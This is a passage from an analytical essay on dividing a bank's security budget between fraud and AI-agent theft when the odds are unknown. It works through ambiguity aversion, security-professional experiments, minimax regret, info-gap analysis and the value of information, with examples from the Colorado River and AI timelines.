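Insurance is a form of self-insurance in this model, so ambiguity aversion raises the demand for it. When the doubt concerns whether a loss will happen, the best policy has an ordinary deductible, and ambiguity aversion makes that deductible smaller. When the doubt concerns the largest loss, the best policy can leave the policyholder slightly richer after a large loss than after a small one. In one of Alary and colleagues' examples, the possible losses are 1 and 2, the doubt falls mostly on the larger one, and the best contract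 pays 0.41 for the smaller and 1.63 for the larger. A bank may struggle to find this kind of cover for AI theft at a good price, since insurers tend to charge more when they don't know the odds either.

### A defence that may not work

The case Berger considered implausible is quite likely with new defences against AI attacks. The more the bank spends on a defence that nobody has tested properly, the more the bank's result depends on whether the defence works. Alary and colleagues found that ambiguity aversion lowers self-protection in this situation under much the same conditions as before, though now for two reasons instead of one.

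To separate this doubt from doubt about the threat, suppose the bank knows that E is $16m but thinks there is a 50% chance that its defence against AI theft will do nothing. If the defence works, it divides the loss by 1 + z as usual.

| What the bank doesn't know | Expected value | Smooth model, squared losses | Worst-case rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether E is $1m or $64m | $1.5m | $2.35m | $4.0m |
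| Whether the defence works (E is $16m) | $1.6m | $1.4m | $0 |
| Both | $0.9m | $1.6m | $0 |

The figures are the amounts spent on AI theft. When the bank doubts only the defence, it spends less on AI theft under the more cautious rules and more on fraud controls that it knows are effective. Under the worst-case rule, a bank that was ready to spend $4m on AI theft spends nothing once it admits that the defence might fail, because in the worst case the whole $4m is wasted.

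So a precautionary argument can support spending on either threat, depending on which doubt an adviser raises. Stressing that nobody knows how capable AI agents will become favours the emerging threat, while stressing that nobody knows whether the new monitoring product works favours the current one. The board should ask about both doubts. When both are included, as in the last row, the smooth model still allocates more to AI theft than expected value does, because in this example the doubt about E is much larger than the doubt about the defence. A philanthropic funder has a similar problem if it is unsure about both the danger and whether its grants reduce it.

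The table also gives the bank a reason to prefer measures it can test before an attack. Staff can test a backup by restoring it and a payment limit by trying to exceed it, but it is harder to test whether a monitor would notice an AI agent that nobody has built yet.

### How professionals respond to unknown odds

Experiments can show whether the people who advise on such budgets are averse to ambiguity. *Risk Perception and Attitude in Information Security Decision-making* (Mersinas, 2016) tested 59 security professionals, who averaged 9.6 years in the industry, and 58 students. Participants stated the most they would pay to avoid each of 12 lotteries in which they could only lose. One lottery carried a 5% chance of losing $50. Three other versions replaced the 5% with "between 0% and 10%", the $50 with a loss between $20 and $80, or both. If every value in a range was equally likely, all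 four versions had the same expected loss. The other eight lotteries repeated these versions with chances centred on 15% and 50%.

| Chance of loss | Expected loss | Professionals: exact figures | Professionals: ranges for both | Students: exact figures | Students: ranges for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $2.50 | $6.71 | $8.34 | $9.97 | $16.19 |
| 15% | $7.50 | $9.92 | $13.81 | $12.81 | $18.59 |
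| 50% | $25.00 | $22.81 | $25.64 | $23.93 | $24.22 |

The professionals offered between 12% and 39% more, on average, when both figures were vague, and Mersinas found this difference statistically significant at all three probability levels. But their offers, relative to the expected loss, varied more with the probability than with the vagueness of the figures. Professionals would pay well over twice the expected loss to avoid an exact 5% chance, and slightly less than the expected loss to avoid an exact 50% chance. This suggests that security staff may overspend on rare threats even when they know the odds, and that ambiguity adds to this bias. The students showed the same pattern, and their offers were further from the expected loss at the two lower levels.

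The results also don't show clearly whether vague probabilities or vague losses bothered the professionals more. At the 5% level, a vague probability raised the average offer by five cents, whereas a vague loss raised it by $1.76. At 15%, the vague probability had the larger effect. The amounts were small, the lotteries had no security context, and the participants had no financial reason to state their offers carefully because their rewards depended on a separate set of choices.

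In a follow-up, *Measuring Attitude towards Risk Treatment Actions amongst Information Security Professionals*, Mersinas, Hartig and colleagues (2016) studied whether professionals prefer to make losses smaller or less likely. They asked 78 people, most of them working in security, about a breach that would cost $75,000. With a 5% chance of a breach, participants would pay $10,534 on average to halve the loss but only $7,765 to halve the chance, although either change reduces the expected loss by $1,875. The preference for smaller losses also appeared at 15%, but it was not statistically significant at 50% and was absent when the same people saw abstract lotteries.

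This fits Alary and colleagues' prediction that ambiguity favours self-insurance, but only if participants doubted the stated probabilities once they were thinking about security. The experiment gave exact probabilities, so it can't show that they did. The dollar figures are also hard to use. Participants would pay about $12,100 to remove the 5% risk completely, only 15% more than to halve the loss, even though removing the risk saves twice as much. They were probably stating a price for security that sounded reasonable.

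One explanation for ambiguity aversion is that people find complicated probabilities hard to work with. In *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti (2023) tested this by comparing 84 actuaries, who should find such probabilities easy, with 125 social science students. They recruited the actuaries at a professional congress in Berlin and the students in Milan. Participants bet on the colour of a card for a prize of €200 for actuaries and €20 for students. Participants chose the winning colour themselves, so the experimenters could not profit from stacking the deck. The experimenters measured what each bet was worth to each participant by offering them a series of sure amounts.

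The actuaries valued a bet on a deck of unknown composition 19.0% less than one on a deck with equal numbers of red and black cards, and the students valued it 19.1% less. The two groups differed only when the problem was complicated but the odds were known. In one version, the deck had an equal chance of being 25% red or 75% red, so the overall chance of drawing red was 50%. The students marked this bet down by 13.6% and the actuaries by 2.3%, which was not significant after a correction for multiple tests. Students who disliked the complicated bet also tended to dislike the unknown deck, but there was no clear link among the actuaries.

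So training in probability seems to remove the dislike of complexity but not the dislike of unknown odds. The 19% estimate might even be too low. *Randomize at your own Risk* raises the concern that the standard practice of paying for one randomly chosen decision can hide ambiguity aversion, and Aydogan and colleagues used a version of that practice. However, they tested only chances near 50%, and they note that people often prefer the ambiguous option when an event is unlikely, so a bank could not apply the 19% to a rare theft.

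A further experiment suggests that aversion to ambiguity may depend on who else knows the odds. In *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, the economist Daniel Chen argues that participants in a typical urn experiment know less than the experimenter, and that it makes sense to avoid bets against someone better informed. When Chen removed that difference but kept the ambiguity, participants preferred the ambiguous bet. If this result holds up, it justifies more caution about criminals, who may know things about the bank's weaknesses that the bank does not, than about accidents, which involve no opponent.

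### Is it rational to treat unknown odds differently?

The experiments show what people do, but even a preference that experts share could be a mistake. Ellsberg ended the original paper by asking whether people who knowingly choose against the standard theory are "clearly mistaken."

Whelan (2025), in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, shows that for a single bet with two outcomes, an urn with unknown odds is no riskier than one with known odds and the same average chance of winning. Many people defend choosing the known urn by saying that the unknown one is riskier. If someone's average estimate of the chance of winning is μ, the variance of a $1 prize is μ(1 − μ), however unsure they are about the estimate. Suppose the chance is either 20% or 80%, with equal weight on each. The variance within each case is 0.16 and the variance between the cases is 0.09, so the total is 0.25, the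 same as for a fair coin. Whelan suspects that some of what researchers call ambiguity aversion is a mistake in this calculation.

The proof is sound, but it covers only one bet, and the bank faces several attacks with the same unknown chance of success. Suppose there are eight attempts in a year, all with the same chance of success, which is equally likely to be 1% or 8%. If the bank knew the chance was 4.5%, it would have a 4.7% chance of two or more thefts that year. Because it doesn't know, that chance is 6.6%. The average number of thefts is the same in both cases, but an error in the bank's estimate applies to all eight attempts, which makes multiple thefts more likely. If two thefts could ruin the bank, risk alone is a reason to be more careful when the odds are unknown.

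A more serious objection is that ambiguity-averse people can end up acting against their own plans. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein raised it in a 2009 critique of the whole field, and Ellsberg's urn illustrates it. A player who follows the worst-case rule bets on black or yellow, which has a sure two-in-three chance. After the draw, a referee announces that the ball is not yellow and offers the player a switch from black to red. If all 60 of the unknown balls are yellow, a ball that isn't yellow must be red, so the worst-case chance of black is now zero. The worst-case chance of red is one in three, so the player switches. But a player who always switches after hearing "not yellow" has in effect bet on red or yellow, the option the player rejected at the start.

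A player who anticipates this switch has a reason to refuse information. Without the announcement, the bet has a guaranteed expected value of about $67. With the announcement and the switch, its worst-case expected value is about $33. The player would therefore pay up to $33 to prevent the announcement. Free information can never harm someone who maximizes expected value, because they can always ignore it. A decision rule that makes people pay to avoid information looks like a poor guide to a security budget.

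Defenders' simplest reply is that people can make a plan and stick to it. A board can decide in January how it will respond to each possible test result, then follow that plan in June even if the response looks less attractive by then. This works if the board is disciplined enough, although it means doing something in June that is no longer the best choice under its own decision rule.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider gave a mathematical answer in 2003. The inconsistency disappears if any credible view about what the first piece of news will be can be combined with any credible view about what comes after it. This has a serious drawback in the urn example, because the player must then treat some impossible mixtures as credible, including an urn with only red balls. The player then no longer prefers black or yellow to red or yellow, so the theory explains only half of the behaviour it was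 meant to explain. The drawback matters less when nobody knows any exact proportion, as with most AI threats.

The last reply is that expected value makes the bank's choices consistent but gives it no basis for its 10% figure. A board that picks a probability at random and applies it consistently may still lose a great deal of money. Gilboa and others have argued that it can be more rational to admit that several probabilities are credible than to pretend to believe in one. Aydogan and colleagues found that the actuaries' aversion to ambiguity didn't come from an inability to calculate, and they conclude that models of ambiguity may be useful for advising people as well as for describing their choices.

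The objection about information still applies to the bank's strictest rule. Suppose a perfect test could reveal E. A bank that considers it credible that E is certain to be $64m would pay neither to avoid the test nor to have it. The worst possible result is that E is $64m, which the bank has already planned for, so its worst-case loss stays at $25.6m. Refusing to pay for the test is hard to defend when the advisers think $1m is nine times as likely as $64m. If the bank narrows its credible range for the chance of $64m to between 5% and 20%, the test would reduce its worst-case expected loss from $13.7m to $11.6m, and the bank would have good reason to pay for it.

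## Testing a split against many possible futures

The rules so far start from the odds, or a range of odds, and lead to a single split. An analyst can also start from a proposed split and search for futures in which it would go badly wrong. Even if the bank's advisers never agree on how likely a high E is, they might agree on which splits would be disastrous if E were high, and that may be enough to choose a better one.

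### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed the best-known procedure of this kind, *robust decision making*, at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. It grew out of an argument at RAND in the 1980s about computer simulations of war. When Britain sent a task force to the Falkland Islands in 1982, skeptics challenged the model builders to predict how the fighting would go. The model builders declined, saying their models were meant to give insight. Bankes later argued that a model too unreliable for prediction can still be useful if analysts run it many times under different assumptions and study the pattern in the results.

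RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four steps:

1. The people involved list their options, the main uncertainties and the results they care about, and agree on a model that connects them.
2. Analysts run each option through the model in many futures, often thousands, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which each option fails.
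4. They compare the options' costs and weaknesses, revise the weak ones, and start again if no option is good enough.

Suppose the bank counts any remaining expected loss above $20m as a failure. It is unsure how large E is and whether its new defence against AI theft works at all. The bank can find the failure conditions with algebra because its model is simple.

| Fraud / AI theft | If the AI theft defence works, fails when E is above | If it does nothing, fails when E is above |
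| --- | --- | --- |
| $7.0m / $1.0m | $24m | $12m |
| $5.4m / $2.6m | $36m | $10m |
| $4.0m / $4.0m | $36m | $7.2m |

The bank can drop the even split. It is no safer than the middle split if the defence works, and it fails sooner if the defence doesn't work. But this choice depends on the $20m limit. With a limit of $26m, only the even split would pass if the defence worked and E were $64m.

The advisers need only a much rougher idea of the odds to choose between the other two splits. If the defence works and E is either $1m or $64m, the middle split has the lower average loss whenever the chance of $64m is above about 13%. Debating whether the chance is above 13% is easier than agreeing on an exact figure. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that methods like this can repair broken conversations between experts, decision-makers and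 the public.

But analysts can unknowingly bring probabilities back when they choose which futures to test. If they spread their test values of E evenly in dollars between $1m and $64m, the $7m and $1m split fails in 63% of futures even when the defence works. If they make each doubling of E equally common, it fails in only 24%. These percentages depend on how the analysts spaced the test values, so neither is evidence of how likely the split is to fail. The board should instead use the failure condition, an E above $24m, which is the same in both cases.

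### A full application: the Colorado River

In one of the largest applications, the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states began studying the Colorado River in 2010. The river serves nearly 40 million people. The analysts combined historical and projected river flows with six scenarios for demand and two for reservoir operation, which gave 23,508 futures. A computer model then simulated the river month by month from 2012 to 2060.

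One of the study's goals was to keep Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. Under existing management, the lower basin was vulnerable when both the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) From this, planners knew which kind of future to prepare for, but not how likely it was.

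The participants then put together four packages of measures such as desalination, water reuse and conservation. In futures with a declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost between $5.5bn and $7.5bn a year. A package with more environmental measures protected the lake less well but cost less, between $4.75bn and $5.25bn.

In a follow-up study, Bloom (2015) compared fixed plans with plans that added measures only when reservoir levels or river flow fell below set triggers. Keeping the existing management did worst in dry futures, and building everything did worst in wet ones. The flexible plans did reasonably well in both, but none was best in every future. Bloom also found that if the chance of a severe decline in supply was about 30%, the listed measures would probably not be enough, and the region would need more drastic ones such as new water pricing. The planners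 still had to judge how likely a severe decline was, but the analysis had shown them that this was the probability that mattered.

Work on AI has mostly adopted the idea of testing against many futures without doing the computation. A forum post, *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, proposes generating thousands of scenarios instead of preparing for the few that seem most likely. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) looks for where universities' AI policies break down.

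### Minimax regret

Bloom's comparison used *regret*, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the future that actually arrives. If L(x, E) is the bank's expected loss from split x, its regret is

R(x, E) = L(x, E) − the lowest loss any split could achieve at that E.

The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the split whose greatest regret is smallest. If the defence works as usual, the bank's regret is always greatest at one end of the range for E.

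| Fraud / AI theft | Regret if E is $1m | Regret if E is $64m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $8.0m / $0 | $0.01m | $45.5m |
| $7.0m / $1.0m | $0.4m | $14.4m |
| $5.4m / $2.6m | $2.2m | $2.2m |
| $4.0m / $4.0m | $4.9m | $0 |

The rule picks the third row, where the two regrets are equal. The lowest achievable losses at the two ends are $8.1m and $25.6m, a difference of $17.5m. If the bank spends y million dollars on defending against AI theft, its losses at the two ends differ by 63 / (1 + y) million. The regrets are equal when these two differences match, so 1 + y = 63 / 17.5 = 3.6, and the bank spends $2.6m on AI theft.

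A planner using the worst-case rule would choose the even split, which is ideal if E is $64m but wastes $4.9m if E is $1m. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives a more extreme example. If every option does terribly in one scenario, a worst-case planner will choose the one that does slightly less terribly there, even if another would be far better in every other scenario. Minimax regret avoids this because regret includes only losses that a different choice could have prevented. When Anderson and Zachary compared the rules on problems with random costs between 0 and 1, minimax regret had a slightly lower average cost (0.329) than the worst-case rule (0.343).

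They think public planners like minimax regret partly because it requires no probabilities and follows a clear procedure, which helps to avoid suspicion of favouritism. Britain's National Grid uses it each year to help decide which reinforcements to its electricity network to begin. For the bank, this caution costs little. If the advisers' guess of a 10% chance that E is $64m is right, the minimax regret split has an average loss of $12.0m, a little over $0.5m more than the expected-value split.

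The rule still gives some futures more weight than others. The bank's choice is the one an expected-value maximizer would make if the chance of $64m were about 31%. That figure comes entirely from the two ends of the range, and nobody proposed it as an estimate. Anderson and Zachary prove that, under fairly general conditions, a planner choosing n numbers makes a decision that depends on at most n + 1 scenarios. The bank chooses only one number, so its decision depends on two scenarios. Adding a thousand values of E between $1m and $64m would not change its budget for AI theft, but raising the top of the range to $100m would raise that budget to $3.1m.

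One remedy they suggest is to limit how likely the extreme scenarios can be. With the earlier limits of 5% and 20% on the chance of $64m, the bank allocates $2.2m to AI theft whether it minimizes its greatest expected regret or its greatest expected loss, so the limits matter more than the choice of rule.

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) also combines the two approaches. It takes 100 model structures from the climate literature, uses expected values for the uncertain numbers within each one, and applies minimax regret only across the structures. A bank could similarly use expected values for fraud, where it has records, and apply minimax regret only to its disagreements about AI.

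#### Options that nobody chooses

Regret also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose a consultant offers the bank a package that costs the whole $8m and freezes large payments at the first sign of trouble. Including lost business, it would leave the bank with a loss of $18m if E is $1m and $20m if E is $64m. The package's greatest regret is $9.9m, so the bank rejects it. But having it on the list lowers the smallest achievable loss when E is $64m from $25.6m to $20m. This raises the greatest regret of the $5.4m and $2.6m split to $7.8m, compared with $5.6m for the even split. The bank therefore switches to the even split, moving $1.4m from fraud to AI theft, even though it rejected the package.

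Anderson and Zachary show that this weakness is general. If an option is clearly the best in at least one scenario, somebody can make it the minimax regret choice by adding a suitable decoy. They warn that firms competing for public projects could exploit this, and a security vendor could do the same to a bank. The package changes nothing about what either split would lose, so it is hard to see why it should reverse the bank's preference between them, though a defender of regret might say that passing it up should count as a real missed opportunity. A simple precaution is to repeat the calculation without each rejected option in turn and look closely at any whose removal changes the answer.

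#### A test on computer networks

In *Dealing with uncertainty in cybersecurity decision support*, Zhang and Malacaria (2025) tested minimax regret on a problem closer to the bank's. They modelled a network as a map of the routes an attacker could take to a target, and defined risk as the attacker's chance of success on the weakest route. The defender buys controls without knowing exactly how well each one works.

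In one example, a defender who trusts the middle estimate for each control buys two controls and faces a risk of 0.65. A third would not lower this risk, because it doesn't protect the weakest route. If the estimates could be off by 30%, a defender using minimax regret buys the third control as well. It overlaps with one of the others, so it helps when that one turns out to be weak. In one unlucky case, it lowers the risk from 0.78 to 0.455.

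They then ran the rules on randomly generated networks, with the effectiveness of each control uncertain by 50%. Minimax regret lowered the average risk by 5.7% to 9.9% compared with using the middle estimates. Another rule, which minimizes the product of the risks across all the scenarios, did as well or better, with reductions of 5.8% to 11.6%. Planning for the attacker's routes made a much larger difference than either rule. A defender who bought the most effective controls without considering where they sit in the network faced roughly three to six times the risk of one who used the middle estimates but planned for those routes.

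In the simulated examples of *Risk Assessment Uncertainties in Cybersecurity Investments* (2018), uncertain risk estimates changed which strategy an organisation chose but had little effect on its final expected loss. The bank shouldn't rely on this result for AI theft, where its estimates differ by a factor of 64, but it is a reason not to spend months refining estimates that are already fairly close.

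### How wrong can the estimate be?

*Info-gap analysis*, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, replaces the range for E with a target. The decision-maker takes a best estimate and sets a result that would be good enough, then works out how wrong the estimate could be before each option misses the target, and chooses the option that allows the largest error.

Suppose the bank takes its earlier mean of $7.3m as its best estimate of E. If the true E could be higher by a fraction α, a split meets a target loss of T as long as

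64 / (1 + x) + (1 + α) × 7.3 / (9 − x) ≤ T.

For each target, the bank chooses the x that allows the largest α.

| Target loss | AI theft gets | Highest E at which the bank meets the target | Multiple of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $11.5m | $1.5m | $7.3m | 1.0 |
| $12.0m | $1.7m | $8.7m | 1.2 |
| $15.0m | $2.5m | $18.0m | 2.5 |
| $20.0m | $3.3m | $37.7m | 5.2 |
| $25.6m | $4.0m | $64.0m | 8.8 |

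The first row is the expected-value split. If the bank sets its target at the lowest loss that its estimate allows, any increase in E will make it miss that target. By accepting a loss of $15m, it can tolerate an E two and a half times as large as expected.

Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2015), in *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty*, applied the method to a country choosing between high-technology forces and large traditional ones. (Knightian uncertainty is another term for ambiguity.) They assumed that high-technology forces usually keep damage lower but are more likely to fail catastrophically. Under the best estimates of the threat, the government maximizes expected welfare by spending 8.4% of national output on defence, with slightly more than half of that going to high technology.

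If the government will accept a result equivalent to 5% less consumption, it can choose a plan that tolerates errors of 17.9% in the estimates. Total defence spending then rises to 12.4% of output, with traditional forces rising from 3.8% to 6.6% and high technology only from 4.7% to 5.8%. If the original estimates are right, the more cautious plan costs the equivalent of only about 0.5% of consumption. But to tolerate errors of 107%, the government would have to spend about a third of national output on defence.

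These figures come from invented threats, and the preference for traditional forces follows from the assumption about catastrophic failure. The paper's historical example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along its border in the 1930s. Most of the forts worked as designed in 1940, but the German army went around them through the Ardennes. Ben-Gad and colleagues think mobile armoured forces would have been a more robust choice. But armoured forces were the newer idea, which fits awkwardly with the paper's suggestion that a desire for robustness may explain why military planners are so conservative.

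The paper's 2006 version used the same reasoning to explain why governments might spend more on defence when they know much less about wars than about crime. This resembles the bank's choice between AI theft and fraud. The 2006 version also stressed that the plan with the highest expected value has no robustness, which is true only if the government demands that exact value. With a target of $15m, the bank's expected-value split tolerates an E of up to $16.3m, not far below the $18.0m that the best split for that target allows.

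The main difficulty is that the search starts from an estimate nobody trusts. Ben-Gad and colleagues set no upper limit on the error, so an analyst can in principle consider values far from the estimate, but the analyst still measures every error as a percentage of it. The bank's plan for a $15m target fails once E passes $18m, whatever the estimate was. The same plan would seem able to survive an eighteenfold error if the estimate had been $1m, but an error of only about 20% if it had been $15.1m. The board should therefore ignore the relative error and ask whether an E above $18m is plausible.

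Measuring error as a percentage also misses any threat that the first estimate left out. If the bank's advisers give some kind of attack a probability of zero, a 1,000% error still leaves it at zero. And the result depends on which estimates the analyst allows to be wrong. The bank trusted its figure for fraud and doubted only E. If it had allowed both figures to be wrong by the same percentage, the expected-value split would have been the most robust, whatever the target.

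### Measures that help against both threats

When every split fails in at least one of the tested futures, the next step is to look for a new option. The best candidate is often a measure that reduces losses from both current threats and future AI risks, because it helps whichever estimate is right.

The bank can work out when such a measure is worth buying without knowing E. If it spends all $8m on separate defences and divides the money perfectly, its remaining loss is (8 + √E)² / 10. Suppose it spends $1m on a shared measure that cuts both losses by a fraction c, and divides the other $7m perfectly. The remaining loss is then

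(1 − c) × (8 + √E)² / 9.

The term with E is the same in both formulas, so the shared measure is the better buy whenever c is above 10%, for every E in the advisers' range. If it cuts both losses by 20%, the minimax regret plan becomes $1m for the shared measure, about $4.8m for fraud and $2.2m for AI theft. The remaining loss is then lower than under the $5.4m and $2.6m split, falling from $10.3m to $9.1m if E is $1m, and from $27.8m to $24.7m if E is $64m. The new plan also does better in the test with the $20m limit, failing only when E is above $45m, or above about $14m if the separate AI theft defence does nothing.

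Several ordinary security measures can work this way. If most staff accounts and AI agents cannot send payments, an attacker, human or machine, gains much less by taking one over. Fast patching closes a hole before anyone can use it. Tested backups and a practised incident response team limit the damage when an intruder gets in anyway.

Brian Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a similar argument for companies and countries. Jackson describes four futures between extreme abundance and catastrophe, all with large benefits from AI but with different amounts of harm from accidents and misuse. Resilience protects profits in the better futures and may decide whether an organisation survives in the worse ones. The argument supports some spending on resilience in all four, but it relies on narratives and doesn't show how much to spend. *Artificial General Intelligence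 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that preparing for difficult scenarios often produces tools that are also useful in easier ones. This is true of a limit on payments, but probably not of a detector built only to spot criminal AI agents, which would be of little use if few such agents appeared.

A measure that sounds general may still help mainly against one threat. Backups, for example, are valuable against ransomware but do almost nothing about stolen card numbers. Suppose the bank's $1m measure cuts the loss from AI theft by 20% but the loss from fraud by only 5%. It is then worth buying only if E is above about $15m, so the decision again depends on the bank's estimate of E.

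Even measures that reduce both losses equally become less attractive as the bank buys more of them. To be worthwhile, the first shared million has to cut both losses by more than 10%. The second has to cut the remaining losses by more than 11%, and the third by more than 12.5%, because each million comes out of a smaller remaining budget for separate defences. The shared measures also have falling returns. Once the bank installs important patches within a day, installing them within an hour may prevent few extra losses.

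Even together, these measures won't prevent every loss. Patching won't stop an employee from obeying a cloned voice, and limits on access rights don't help when the attacker controls an account that needs to send large payments. An incident response team may arrive after the money has gone. Shared measures can also fail against both threats at once, for example if an attacker takes over the system that controls everyone's access. The bank will therefore still need some defences designed for each threat, and must divide whatever money is left between them.

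## Working out what better information is worth

Before it divides that money, the bank could spend some of it to find out how large E is. A test, a consultant's study or a year of careful record-keeping might show whether E is closer to $1m or $64m. None of these stops a theft by itself, so each is worth buying only if it leads the bank to a better split. The *value of information* is the resulting fall in expected loss.

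### The value of certainty

Take the advisers' two figures again, a 90% chance that E is $1m and a 10% chance that it is $64m. With no further information, the bank's best split puts about $1.5m into AI theft and leaves an expected loss of $11.45m. Now suppose a perfect test could reveal E before the bank spends anything. If E is $1m, the bank puts only $0.1m into AI theft and its loss is $8.1m. If E is $64m, it divides the money evenly and its loss is $25.6m. The bank doesn't know in advance which result it will get, so it weights the two losses by their chances:

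0.9 × 8.1 + 0.1 × 25.6 = 9.85.

The *expected value of perfect information* is the difference between $11.45m and $9.85m, or $1.6m. In symbols, with L(x, E) as the loss from split x, it is

min [0.9 L(x, 1) + 0.1 L(x, 64)] − [0.9 min L(x, 1) + 0.1 min L(x, 64)],

where each minimum is over all possible splits. The bank picks one split for both cases in the first bracket, and a separate split for each case in the second. No study of E can be worth more than this, so the bank can turn down a $2m study without asking how accurate it is.

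About half of the $1.6m comes from the chance of good news, which a board overlooks if it commissions threat research only to find out whether things are worse than it thought. If E is $1m, the bank saves about $0.9m by moving money back to fraud defense. If E is $64m, it saves about $8.3m, but the $1m result is nine times as likely.

Information has value only if at least one possible finding would change the decision and would arrive in time to do so. If the perfect test took six months, half of the year's losses would already have happened under the old split, so the test would be worth at most $0.8m this year.

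### Tests that are sometimes wrong

Suppose instead that a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether E is high or low. It gives a high result in 26% of all cases, made up of 8% that are correct (0.1 × 0.8) and 18% that are false alarms (0.9 × 0.2). After a high result, the chance that E is $64m is therefore 8/26, or 31%. The bank works out the new mean of E after each result and applies the square-root rule to it.

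| Test result | Chance of this result | Chance that E is $64m | AI theft gets | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 26% | 31% | $2.6m | $15.7m |
| Low | 74% | 3% | $0.7m | $9.3m |

The two losses, weighted by the chances of the results, average about $10.95m. This imperfect test is therefore worth about $0.5m, less than a third as much as a perfect one. It is worth so much less because a high E is rare, which makes most of the alarms false.

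The bank gets the $0.5m only if it allows for the test's errors. A board that fully trusted every result would spend $4m on AI theft after each alarm and $0.1m after each low result. Its expected loss would be about $11.52m, slightly more than without the test.

The same test can also be worth different amounts to different buyers. A bank with a budget of only $1m should spend all of it on defending against fraud unless the mean of E is above $16m.

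| Accuracy of the test | Value to a bank with $8m | Value to a bank with $1m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $0 | $0 |
| 70% | $0.21m | $0 |
| 80% | $0.50m | $0.05m |
| 90% | $0.94m | $0.35m |
| 100% | $1.60m | $1.07m |

A high result from the 70% test raises the mean of E to about $14m, nearly double the earlier mean. The smaller bank would still spend everything on fraud, so it should not pay for the test.

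These values assume that the money for the test comes from outside the $8m. If it comes out of the $8m, each dollar spent on testing is a dollar less for defence, which would have saved about $1.15 at this level of spending. The bank should then pay at most about $0.43m for the 80% test and $1.4m for the perfect one.

### Learning from early spending

A bank can also learn by buying a small amount of defence as a pilot and seeing whether it works. In one of the earlier cases, the bank knew E was $16m but thought there was a 50% chance that its defence against AI theft would do nothing. Its best split left an expected loss of $19.7m. If the bank could find out first whether the defence worked, it would spend $2.3m on it if it did and nothing if it didn't, and the expected loss would fall to about $18.8m. A pilot that settled the question would therefore be worth almost $1m, even if it prevented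 no thefts. If the pilot took $0.3m from the same budget, the bank would still be about $0.6m better off.

This is the strongest argument for spending something on a poorly understood threat before there is a case for spending a lot. But a pilot may not show whether the defence works. Suppose the bank installs the defence in half of its systems for six months and counts thefts, as it could to test a defence against ordinary fraud. Even if E is $64m and the defence is useless, there is about an 85% chance that no theft will happen in that half, which is the same result a perfect defence would produce. To learn anything useful, the bank would have to stage its own attacks and count how many the defence stops.

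Waiting for losses is also a slow way to learn about E. The advisers' high figure assumes eight serious attempts a year, each with an 8% chance of success. After a year without a theft, the chance that E is $64m falls from 10% to about 5.5%. The bank learns less from such a year if its defences are better. If it has spent $4m on preventing AI theft, the chance falls only to about 9%, because there would probably have been no theft even if E were $64m.

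Counting attempts is much more informative, because the low figure is based on two attempts a year and the high figure on eight. If attempts arrive at random at one of these two rates, and staff notice all of them, three attempts in a year would lower the chance that the high figure is right to under 2%, and seven would raise it to about 82%. The bank could get this information by logging blocked intrusions properly, which probably costs much less than most tests.

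Capability tests help with other parts of the estimate. The advisers disagree by a factor of two about how likely an AI agent is to get into the bank's systems, but by a factor of four about how likely an intruder would then be to complete a theft. If the bank can afford only one test, it should probably test the second step, by giving an agent a foothold in a copy of the payment system and seeing how far it gets. Testing the first step might be more dramatic but leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

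Banks can share what they learn, whereas a payment limit at one bank protects only that bank. If five similar banks face the same uncertainty about E, an 80% test is worth about $0.5m to each and $2.5m to the five together. No single bank would pay $2m for it, but a supervisor or a foundation could reasonably do so if the result applied to all five.

The bank learns nothing useful from early spending if nobody records the results, or if it would make the full purchase whatever the pilot showed. It learns little if attackers' tools change before it can use the results. In each case, the bank should judge the spending only by the losses it prevents.

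### What a funder gains from knowing AI timelines

One of the largest unknowns for a philanthropic funder is when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, will arrive. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates how much a funder would gain from knowing. It uses a model from *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) that calculates how much a funder should spend each year to raise the chance that AGI goes well.

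Cook compared a short-timelines view, with a 50% chance of AGI by 2027, and a medium-timelines view, with a 50% chance by 2039. For each view, Cook found the best spending schedule and then checked how well it would do if the other view were right. The results below are chances of success, adjusted so that later success counts for less. They assume medium difficulty, meaning a 10% chance of success if AGI arrived immediately.

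| Timelines that turn out to be right | Schedule for short timelines | Schedule for medium timelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 21.3% | 17.8% |
| Medium | 12.7% | 17.2% |

A funder who wrongly believed in medium timelines would therefore gain 20% from correcting the mistake, and one who wrongly believed in short timelines would gain 35%. (The summary at the top of Cook's post instead gives the larger gain, 40%, to the funder who wrongly believed in medium timelines, but the worked results and the later discussion agree with the table.) In a second model, where the funder chooses whether to build up staff and skills or use them on urgent work, the gains were 18% and about 45%.

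These percentages are what the funder gains after discovering that its view was completely wrong. To decide whether research is worth paying for, the funder has to multiply them by the chance of making that discovery. If a funder is 90% confident in short timelines, even research certain to find the truth would raise the chance of success by at most 10% of the 4.5-point gap in the bottom row, or 0.45 percentage points.

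Cook also found that a new schedule brought little or no gain if a funder's credence in short timelines changed by less than ten percentage points, and that even a move from 40% to 60% made very little difference. The bank example shows a similar pattern. If the chance that E is $64m rises from 10% to 15%, adjusting the split saves only about $0.08m, because a nearly right split costs only slightly more than the best one. So a funder should pay for forecasting that could overturn a confident view, and worry less about refining a moderate one.

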